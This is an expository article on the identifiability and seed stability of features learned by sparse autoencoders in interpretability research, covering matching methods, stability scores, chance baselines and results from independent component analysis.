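# Identifiability and seed stability of interpretable features in neural networks

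## What a feature is, and when two sets of features count as the same

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes, in terms that people can check. They usually start by breaking the network's internal activity into *features*, parts that each stand for something nameable, such as text in French or the mention of a dog. They read these features to monitor the network, or change them to alter its behavior.

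Both uses assume that the features belong to the network. But most methods for extracting features start from random numbers, and a second run with different random numbers may return a different list. *Identifiability* is the theory of when the data and method together allow only one answer. *Seed stability*, its practical counterpart, is the degree to which a feature reappears when someone trains the method again with a different random seed. To judge either, we must first decide which differences between two lists matter, since some, such as the order of the entries, are trivial.

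### Activations and neurons

At each layer, a network computes a vector of numbers, called the *activation*, for each input position (roughly, each word of a text). In many layers, each coordinate of that vector is the output of one neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that some neurons track a single property of the input, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they fire for several unrelated things.

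Geometry partly explains why one neuron can respond to several features. Suppose each feature is a direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Take a layer with two neurons and two features, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron's activation rises when either feature is present, because both directions have a positive first component. The architecture determines the neuron axes and training determines the feature directions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the two need not match. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that even orthogonal features make neurons polysemantic when they are rotated away from the neuron axes.

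The other part is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so a reading along one direction also includes a small contribution from the features that overlap with it. Networks can tolerate this when features are sparse, because two overlapping features seldom occur on the same input. In the smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through, two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder still leaves half of the variance unexplained. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which superposition may cause in some cases.

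Nobody can simply read the features off the neurons, so some method has to find the directions. The features it returns are called *learned features*. A *true feature* is one assumed to have generated the data.

### The sparse autoencoder

The most widely used such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a *code* $z$, a list of coefficients that are mostly zero:

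$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$, and $\sigma$ is a function that zeroes most entries. A decoder then adds up the *atoms* $d_i$, which are the columns of the *dictionary* $D$, in the amounts that the code gives:

$$\hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training lowers the loss

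$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(z)$$

in which the first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt activation falls from the original. The second term penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity is worth in lost accuracy. The dictionary normally has more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, train SAEs on a small open language model, Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 coordinates; the dictionary has 4,096 atoms, and each code uses 40 of them. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. People supply the names afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs on which an atom is active.

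The common variants differ in how they make the code sparse:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes negative entries and charges for the summed size of the rest.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and zeroes all others, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps $k$ entries per input on average over a batch, which lets one input use more atoms than another.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes whatever falls below it and passes larger values unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active features.

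*Steering* means changing an activation while the network runs, in order to change its output. The simplest method adds a multiple of a direction, replacing $x$ by $x + \alpha d_i$, and runs the later layers on the result. Another method edits the code, by raising $z_i$ or setting it to zero, and then decodes it. Because the decoder is linear, raising $z_i$ by $\alpha$ moves the reconstruction by $\alpha d_i$, so the two procedures differ only by the SAE's reconstruction error. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, take their steering vectors from a decoder; other researchers compute them from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept. How much we can learn about a feature from successful steering depends partly on how easily the same data could have yielded another direction.

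### Three descriptions of one activation

Take the two directions from before as atoms, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and leave out the bias. The code (2, 1) gives the activation

$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$$

The atoms $2d_2 = (1.2, 1.6)$ and $d_1/2 = (0.5, 0)$ with the code (0.5, 4) give the same vector, (0.6, 0.8) + (2, 0). Only the order and scale of the atoms have changed, and hardly anyone would call this a different set of features.

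The atoms $d_1 + d_2 = (1.6, 0.8)$ and $d_1 - d_2 = (0.4, -0.8)$ also work. With the code (1.5, 0.5), they again give (2.4, 1.2) + (0.2, −0.4) = (2.6, 0.8). Each new unit mixes both old ones, though, so turning up the first unit turns up $d_1$ and $d_2$ together.

The general rule behind all three is that, for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Dz = (DM^{-1})(Mz)$$

so any such change to the code can be cancelled by a change to the dictionary, and the reconstruction loss is blind to it. A wider sample of activations may still favour one description. An activation that contains only $d_1$, with code (2, 0), becomes (1, 1) in the mixed description, which needs two atoms where one would do. An activation with code (0, 1) becomes (0.5, −0.5), which an SAE restricted to non-negative codes cannot express at all. Results on identifiability are largely attempts to state when considerations like these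 leave one description standing.

### The ladder of ambiguities

A set of features is *identifiable up to* some type of transformation if any two solutions that fit the data equally well differ only by a transformation of that type. Four types recur in the literature. Here $\pi$ is a reordering, and a prime marks the second solution.

| Two solutions may differ by | In symbols | What survives | What does not |
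|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | $z'_i = c_i\, z_{\pi(i)}$, with $c_i \neq 0$ | Each feature's line in activation space, the inputs on which it is active, ratios between its values | Order, units, sign |
| Permutation and component-wise transforms | $z'_i = h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$, with $h_i$ invertible | The separateness of features: each new one depends on exactly one old one | Ratios and spacing between values |
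| Mixing within blocks | $z'_B = h_B(z_B)$ for each group $B$, up to the order of the groups | The groups and, with a linear decoder, the subspace that each group spans | The single features inside a group |
| Any invertible linear map | $z' = Mz$ | The total information, and whatever a linear readout can recover | Single features, groups, sparsity |

The order is based on how much of a single feature is preserved. It is not a strict nesting, because a nonlinear component-wise function is not a linear map.

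Song and colleagues count two sets of SAE features as the same if they differ only by reordering and rescaling, a standard they call "strong feature consistency". Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, trace this standard to Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem on independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. The theorem states that two solutions can differ only by reordering and rescaling if the mixture is linear and noiseless and the sources are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian.

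Colour illustrates mixing within blocks. One program may store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and another as hue, saturation and brightness. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on self-supervised learning, use this example to show that two descriptions can produce identical images. Hue depends on all three of the red, green and blue values, so no coordinate of one scheme is a relabelled coordinate of the other. Yet both schemes keep colour separate from other properties, such as position. The claim that subspaces can be recovered where single features cannot allows for this kind of mixing within each subspace.

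When reconstruction is the only constraint, features are determined only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map. Joshi and colleagues prove this for an autoencoder that reconstructs the *difference* between two activations. With a sparsity constraint, and enough variety in which concepts change together, their model recovers the concepts that change up to permutation and scaling. There are also intermediate cases, such as recovery up to a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between codes, but it can mix individual features as thoroughly as $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$ mix $d_1$ and $d_2$.

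### What the decoder and the conventions settle

Component-wise transforms never arise as an ambiguity for SAEs, because the decoder is linear. Suppose that someone replaces a coefficient $z$ by $h(z)$ and the atom $d$ by $d'$. For the output to stay the same, $h(z)\,d' = z\,d$ must hold for every value of $z$. Then $d'$ must lie along $d$, and $h$ can only multiply by a constant. Cubing, for instance, turns the values 1 and 2 into 1 and 8, and no fixed atom can undo that. (A bias term could absorb a constant shift, but the shift would make every zero coefficient non-zero and ruin the sparsity.)

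A nonlinear decoder $g$ has no such limit. If $h$ cubes a feature, the decoder $g \circ h^{-1}$ can take the cube root first and produce the same output as before. Each feature is therefore determined only up to an invertible function, which can differ between features, unless further assumptions rule this out. In practice, "twice as active" is meaningful for an SAE feature but may not be for a variable recovered by a nonlinear model.

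Two conventions restrict the factor $c_i$. If every atom has length 1, $c_i$ can only be +1 or −1. If the coefficients also cannot be negative, −1 is ruled out, because flipping an atom's sign would require flipping the signs of its coefficients. In the example, $2d_2$ has length 2 and $d_1/2$ has length 0.5, so unit length excludes both, and only the order of $d_1$ and $d_2$ can still vary.

Not every SAE uses both fixed-length atoms and non-negative coefficients. The ReLU version that Song and colleagues train leaves the lengths free and uses the penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i| \lVert d_i \rVert$, so doubling an atom and halving its coefficient changes neither term of the loss. (With a plain L1 penalty and no limit on length, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by lengthening atoms and shrinking coefficients.) If coefficients must be non-negative, a property that runs in both directions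 needs two atoms, $d$ and roughly $-d$, as Nelson and colleagues note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Their preferred variants allow negative coefficients, so their definition of "the same" ignores signs.

That definition also requires both the dictionary and the code to match, because two SAEs could have identical atoms and still represent the same activation with different features. If we add a third atom, $d_3 = (0, 1)$, to the example, then (2.6, 0.8) equals both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $2.6d_1 + 0.8d_3$. Each code uses two unit-length atoms from the same dictionary, with positive coefficients.

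### Agreement between runs, and truth

Comparing two solutions with each other is one thing, and comparing either with the truth is another. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues give the two properties separate definitions. Let $f_\theta$ be the representation that a model computes with parameters $\theta$, and consider all the parameters that minimise the expected loss. The model has *statistical identifiability* up to a set of transformations $\mathcal{H}$ if, for any two such minimisers $\theta$ and $\theta'$, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

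$$\lVert f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. It has *structural identifiability* if, for every minimiser, some $h$ satisfies

$$\lVert h \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $u$ stands for the true features assumed to have generated the data. Reizinger and colleagues draw much the same line and speak of relative and absolute identifiability. The plain word "identifiable" is treacherous here. Joshi and colleagues use it for recovery of the true factors, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses it for agreement between runs.

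If two runs both recover the truth $u$, they agree up to a transformation in $\mathcal{H}$. Suppose $h \circ f = u$ for one run and $h' \circ f' = u$ for the other. Then $f = h^{-1} \circ h' \circ f'$, and $h^{-1} \circ h'$ is in $\mathcal{H}$ because $\mathcal{H}$ is a group, so inverting and composing its transformations gives another member. If each run is only within $\delta$ of the truth, the two runs are within $2C\delta$ of each other, where $C$ limits how far the transformations can stretch distances. Hence, if two minimisers disagree by more than $2C\delta$, the method does not recover $u$ to within $\delta$.

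The argument assumes that there is one true set of features and that each run is meant to recover all of it. Two dictionaries too small to hold every true feature might each recover a different subset. They would then disagree, even though every atom in both could match a true feature.

The converse fails. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression on data from a nonlinear relation. Suppose $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting line is $y = x - 1/6$, and with enough data every analyst will find it, although the true relation is a curve. The same can happen with directions. Principal component analysis finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, and in ordinary cases it returns the same ones (up to sign) every time. It can never return both $d_1$ and $d_2$, because they are about 53 degrees apart and so not orthogonal. Perfect agreement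 may thus reflect a bias common to every run. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, accordingly treats consistency as necessary for taking a feature seriously, but not as a full causal guarantee.

These definitions concern exact minimisers and unlimited data, but training in seed experiments uses finite data and may stop short of the minimum. Two SAEs may disagree because the loss has several equally good solutions, or because one of the runs missed the best one. Changing the SAE seed tests the extraction method on the same network, while changing the network's own seed produces a different network, which may not contain the same features.

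## How a seed-stability test is carried out

To test seed stability, researchers train the SAE several times, varying something between runs such as the random seed, then pair up the atoms of the resulting dictionaries and score the pairs. They need to pair the atoms because their order is arbitrary, so atom 12 in one run may not correspond to atom 12 in another. The choices made at each step can make the same SAEs look mostly stable or mostly unstable.

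### Choosing what varies

| What differs between runs | What stays the same | What disagreement points to |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's initial weights | Network, data, data order | Training can end in several places on the same data |
| The order of the data | Network, data, initial weights | The path of training affects the result |
| The sample of data | Network, initial weights | The features depend on which texts the sample happened to contain |
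| The studied network's own seed | The network's architecture and training data | The networks hold different features, or the SAE is unstable on each of them |

Most published tests vary only the initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, read the code of Song and colleagues and found the same setup. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also share the data order and warn that this probably makes their runs easier to match. Another team repeating the work would normally shuffle its data differently, so these tests may overstate how many of the same features it would find.

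Fixing the starting dictionary and varying only the data order, as the original evaluation of one SAE variant did, is a much weaker test. Brzozowski and Chung show how much the starting point matters with ordinary TopK SAEs trained on a vision network's (DINOv2) activations for pictures of rabbits. When two runs began from random dictionaries, their matched atoms ended at an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.433. When both began from the same cluster centres of the data, the distance was 0.068. The second pair ended close together because they started from the same dictionary, not because training made them converge.

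A seed-stability test can measure the distance between runs throughout training. If the data make the runs converge towards a common solution, the distance starts high and falls. For randomly initialised TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, it fell to about 0.17 within 50 million tokens.

Researchers can also compare SAEs without realising that they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 language models, started from the same seed. This may partly explain why earlier researchers found good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers in that collection.

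When researchers compare networks trained with different seeds, they also need to run an ordinary SAE-seed test on each network, comparing SAEs that differ only in their seed. Otherwise they cannot tell whether differences in the features come from the networks or from the instability of the SAEs.

### Matching the atoms

The next step is to compute the cosine between every atom of run A and every atom of run B. It is 1 when two atoms point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Suppose each dictionary has three atoms:

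| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

*Nearest-neighbour matching* takes the largest entry in each row. This pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, pairs $a_3$ with $b_3$, and leaves $b_2$ unmatched. The average cosine is 0.90.

*One-to-one matching* uses every atom exactly once and chooses the pairing with the largest total cosine. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total of 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.95 = 2.15. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.95 = 2.40, the largest total of the six possible pairings, with an average of 0.80. The Hungarian algorithm finds this optimum without trying every pairing. Because it maximises the total and not each atom's own cosine, $a_1$ is matched with $b_2$ at 0.60 even though its cosine with $b_1$ is 0.90.

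With a match threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching finds a match for all three atoms of run A, while one-to-one matching finds a match for only two. Nearest-neighbour results also depend on which run comes first. Starting from run B, the nearest neighbour of $b_2$ is $a_1$, with a similarity of 0.60, so only two of B's atoms pass. One-to-one matching is better for testing whether two dictionaries are the same up to reordering, because it reveals when one run has duplicated an atom. Nearest-neighbour matching is enough to check whether a particular feature has a counterpart in the other run.

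The two rules usually agree on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of atoms had the same cosine under both. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that 97.8% of the features matched under at least one rule were matched under both.

The Hungarian algorithm needs more time and memory than nearest-neighbour matching. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the dictionary makes matching about eight times slower. EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, reports that a standard implementation took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory for dictionaries of 131,000 atoms. At that size, the table of cosines alone has about 17 billion entries. Nearest-neighbour matching needs the same cosines, but a program can compute them in blocks and keep only the largest in each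 row. Researchers who have many runs, or who measure the distance repeatedly during training, therefore tend to use nearest-neighbour matching.

### Scoring the match

The simplest score is the share of atoms whose decoder cosine with their match reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. This threshold is looser than it sounds, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees between an atom and its match. At that angle, an atom of length 1 has a component of length 0.70 along its match and one of length 0.71 at right angles to it.

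Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) as well as a decoder direction, and the encoder direction determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation. They run the one-to-one matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. EleutherAI's stated reason for the 0.7 threshold is that it excludes over 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagree.

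Song and colleagues average the cosines instead of counting those above a threshold. Their *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC) for two dictionaries of $n$ atoms is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\rvert$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In the example it is 0.80. Because of the absolute value, an atom and its exact opposite count as a perfect match, which is too generous for SAEs with non-negative codes, where the two are separate features.

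PW-MCC describes a whole dictionary. To score single features, Gerasimov and colleagues take one run as the anchor, train $N$ more, and estimate a *reappearance probability* for each anchor atom $d_i$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The estimate $\hat{p}_i$ is the fraction of the other runs that contain an atom matching feature $i$ within the threshold. In this study, a feature counts as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Of the 95 comparison runs, a stable feature must reappear in at least 91.

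Few teams can do so many runs. Lim and colleagues mostly compare an anchor with two other runs and require a match in both. A feature that reappears in 70% of runs would have a 49% chance (0.7²) of passing that test. With four comparison runs, the chance drops to 24%. So calling a feature "stable" means less in a three-seed study than in a large one, even if both use the same threshold.

All these scores compare directions. Nelson and colleagues, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also compare the codes, because two SAEs with matching dictionaries can still produce different codes. They pair the atoms with the Hungarian algorithm, run both SAEs on the same inputs, and reorder the second SAE's codes to match the first's. They then use two measures. The first is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. If each code has 40 active features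 and 30 are shared, this overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. The second is the length of the difference between the aligned codes, divided by the average length of a code. This measure is also sensitive to differences in how strongly the shared features fire.

In a crowded dictionary, an atom might reach the 0.7 threshold with a neighbouring direction that is not its true counterpart. Codes can also be used to check for this. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of each stable feature with those of its match, token by token. The median correlation was 0.90 in their sparser SAEs, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03.

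Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction and code in one number. On a given input, a feature adds $z\,d$ to the reconstruction and its match adds $z'd'$. If both atoms have length 1, the squared difference between these contributions, summed over inputs and divided by the squared size of the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all inputs, and $r$ is the size of the second set of coefficients relative to the first. Li treats a pair as equivalent if this error is at most 0.25. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can never qualify. Even if the two features fire in perfect proportion ($\rho = 1$), the lowest possible error is 0.51, at $r = 0.7$.

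Li also tests whether matched features have similar effects on the network's output. The test removes a feature from the activations of an image network, runs the later layers, and records the change in the output. It then does the same with the feature's match and compares the two changes, again with a limit of 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the dictionary size. At one layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed, so passing a cosine threshold does not reliably show that two features are interchangeable.

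### The chance level

Two dictionaries with nothing in common would still score above zero, because matching selects the best of many candidates. For random directions we can calculate how far above. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the largest of $n$ standard normal values is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The best cosine between one atom and $n$ unrelated atoms is therefore about

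$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16384}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

for 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions. The approximation runs slightly high, and the true average is nearer 0.14. A cosine of 0.7 would be more than 19 standard deviations from the mean, so random directions essentially never reach it.

Increasing the number of atoms from 16,384 to 131,072 raises the chance level only to about 0.18. The dimension matters much more. One of the synthetic tests by Song and colleagues uses 16 features in 8 dimensions, where the best match among 16 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.6 with a given feature. Scores from small synthetic problems and from language models therefore can't be compared directly.

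The best cosine among many random directions is much higher than the typical one. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, give 0.035 as the average absolute cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions. The best of 16,384 such cosines would be about 0.19.

Real activations usually have a large mean, and vectors that share a large component have similar directions even if they otherwise differ. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres of Pythia-160M activations, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. If all the atoms of two dictionaries shared a component large enough to give an average cosine of 0.362 and were otherwise random, an atom's best match among 16,384 would have a cosine of about 0.46 instead of 0.16. Activations also vary far more in some directions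 than in others. Random atoms confined to 50 of the 768 dimensions would have best-match cosines above 0.5.

No formula covers all of this, so researchers need an empirical baseline, and each kind removes something different:

- Lim and colleagues rotate one of the two dictionaries at random. This keeps the angles among its own atoms but destroys any correspondence with the other run. No rotated pair reached 0.7. However, the rotation also moves the crowded regions, so it cannot detect agreement that arises only because both runs crowd into the same part of the space.
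- Li trains SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, which keeps the crowding and discards any finer structure. In the test of removing features, one pair out of 5,120 passed.
- Gerasimov and colleagues train SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random, untrained weights, to see how much stability comes from what the network has learned. Few of those features were stable.

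### How the same runs can look stable or unstable

Jedryszek and Crook trained small SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one set-up, the average nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.48, and 48% of atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.7. Only 1.7% of features were shared under the strict rule that encoder and decoder matchings must agree. The proportion of features counted as recurring therefore depends heavily on the matching rule.

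The average cosine and the share of atoms above a threshold can rank two methods in opposite orders. In the same experiments, one set-up with a penalty on large weights had an average cosine of 0.51 but only 7% of atoms above 0.7, so most atoms matched moderately well. Another had a lower average, 0.39, but 43% of atoms above 0.7. Its remaining atoms must average less than about 0.16, so the dictionary splits into close matches and very poor ones. The distribution of cosines would show this difference.

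The share of features counted as stable also depends on the threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised theirs, the share fell for every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types did not change. Comparing methods at the same threshold is therefore safer than quoting the percentage for any one of them.

A stability score over the full dictionary includes the atoms of dead features, which never fire and so contribute nothing to any reconstruction. In SAEs that used 256 atoms per input, Lim and colleagues found that 3.4% of all features were stable, compared with about 16% of the features that fired often enough to count as live. Dead atoms lower the score when runs start from different weights and would raise it when runs start from the same weights, because an atom that never receives an update stays where it started.

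Studies also define dead features differently. Lim and colleagues count a feature as alive if it fires at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, whereas Jedryszek and Crook require a cosine similarity above 0.1 between its encoder and decoder vectors. Features that fire rarely are a milder problem, but they still tend to match less well than common ones, so Song and colleagues ask for scores broken down by firing frequency.

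Dictionary size also affects the score. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, SAEs with 160 atoms were trained on data built from 80 true features. They scored 0.95 when compared with the true features but only 0.77 when compared with each other, because different runs used the spare atoms differently. The score can also mislead when the dictionaries differ in size. The general form of Song and colleagues' score divides by the number of atoms in the smaller dictionary, so a small dictionary contained entirely within a large one scores a perfect 1, whatever else the large one contains.

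### What a test report should state

A percentage of stable features means little without details of how the SAEs were trained and how their features were matched. In one of their main experiments, for example, Lim and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs on one billion tokens of activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 8,192 atoms, with 64 active per input. The runs used the same data order and differed only in their initial weights. The researchers matched atoms by nearest neighbour on decoder directions, and counted an atom as stable if its best match had a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs. By this rule, 64% of all atoms were stable, while 97% of all atoms were live. The average best cosine was 0.79, and no atom reached 0.7 when matched against a randomly rotated dictionary.

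A fuller report would add the distribution of cosines, the share of features that are stable at each firing frequency, and the overlap of the codes. It would also include runs with different data orders and a comparison of how matched features affect the network's output, neither of which Lim and colleagues have tested.

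## The case that features can be recovered: results on hidden variables

Researchers who expect single features to be recoverable usually assume that an unknown function mixed some hidden variables and that we observe only the mixture. They then try to prove when the distribution of the mixture determines the hidden variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering. This property is called structural identifiability, and its oldest theory comes from independent component analysis (ICA), the technique behind Comon's theorem. For example, if two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA tries to recover the separate voices.

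### Linear mixtures and the Gaussian exception

In linear ICA, the hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_n$, called *sources*, are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. We observe $x = Az$ for some unknown matrix $A$. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) lists reordering, rescaling and constant shifts of the sources as ambiguities that no method can remove. Gaussian sources add a much worse ambiguity.

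Take two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to

$$e^{-z_1^2/2}\, e^{-z_2^2/2} = e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The samples form a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation by any angle. If $Q$ is such a rotation, then $Qz$ has the same distribution as $z$, and

$$x = Az = (AQ^{-1})(Qz)$$

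explains the data with two new sources. They are again independent and Gaussian, but each mixes both of the old ones. More data cannot help, because the two models assign the same probability to every possible data set.

With two fair coins in place of the Gaussians, each worth +1 or −1, the samples sit on the four corners of a square. Rotating by 45 degrees gives $t_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $t_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. When the coins agree, $t_1$ is ±1.41 and $t_2$ is 0. When they disagree, $t_1$ is 0 and $t_2$ is ±1.41. The new pair is uncorrelated but not independent, because we can tell from either value whether the other is zero. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the pair independent, and those just swap the coins or flip their signs.

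A theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s makes this general. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. So in any second set of independent components formed as weighted sums of the true sources, no two components can share a non-Gaussian source. If only one source is Gaussian, they can't share that one either, because two components with only that source in common would be correlated. Each source therefore appears in exactly one component, which is why Comon's theorem allows one Gaussian source but not two.

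Forré proves that recovery is still possible with added Gaussian noise of any covariance, as long as no source contains an independent Gaussian part of its own. The proof requires the matrix $A$ to have full column rank, so there can be no more sources than observed coordinates.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Suppose instead that $x = f(z)$, where $f$ is any smooth invertible function. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions. Their argument, as Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) summarise it in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, takes any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ and constructs a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. The conditional distribution function does this:

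$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

If $x_1$ is height and $x_2$ is weight, $g$ is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, a tenth of people fall in the lowest tenth, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and this percentile together determine weight. Weight and the height percentile among people of equal weight are also independent, and together they determine height. The same construction works starting from a weighted sum of height and weight. Any observed variable can therefore count as an independent component, whatever produced the data. Assuming that the components are non-Gaussian doesn't help, because a nonlinear function can give a single variable any distribution.

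Another construction preserves even the distribution of each source. Stretch every source until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. Here are two data points from a pair of independent sources spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a rotation of 45 degrees:

| Step | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| True sources | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Stretched to Gaussian | (0, 1.28) | (0, 0) |
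| Rotated | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0, 0) |
| Stretched back | (0.18, 0.82) | (0.50, 0.50) |

The two points differ only in the second true source, but they differ in both new coordinates. Over the whole data set, the new coordinates are still independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) builds an impossibility theorem on this construction. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one hidden factor changes only one coordinate. The theorem covers any two or more independent hidden factors that have a density. Infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution of these factors but make every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. Composing such a map with the generating function gives a second model of exactly the same data.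 A method that uses only the data cannot determine which model produced them, so its output is entangled with respect to at least one of the two.

### How much the seed mattered in 2018

At the time, many researchers hoped to find disentangled factors with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are autoencoders that also penalise codes for departing from a simple fixed distribution, usually independent Gaussians. Locatello and colleagues trained six VAE variants on seven image data sets with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. They used six penalty strengths and 50 seeds for each setting, training more than 12,000 models in total. They scored each one against the known factors with six measures of disentanglement.

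The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the other 41%. Runs with a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with an unlucky one, even when their penalty strength was worse. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), used eight data sets and again found that seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the model.

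Worse, nobody could identify the good runs without labels, because reconstruction error and other label-free scores showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Models retrained with the settings that had scored best under another seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the measure also changed.

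The theorem alone does not explain these numbers, since some runs may have stopped short of the best fit. Locatello and colleagues also note that the theorem covers *arbitrary* generating processes, and that real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. They concluded that researchers should state which structure they rely on.

### An extra observed variable

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), by Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues, gives two ways to make the sources identifiable. One is to restrict $f$, for example to linear functions like an SAE's decoder. The other is to assume more about the distribution of the sources. The best-known results of this second kind use an *auxiliary variable* $u$ recorded with each observation, such as the time, a class label, or the text that accompanies an image.

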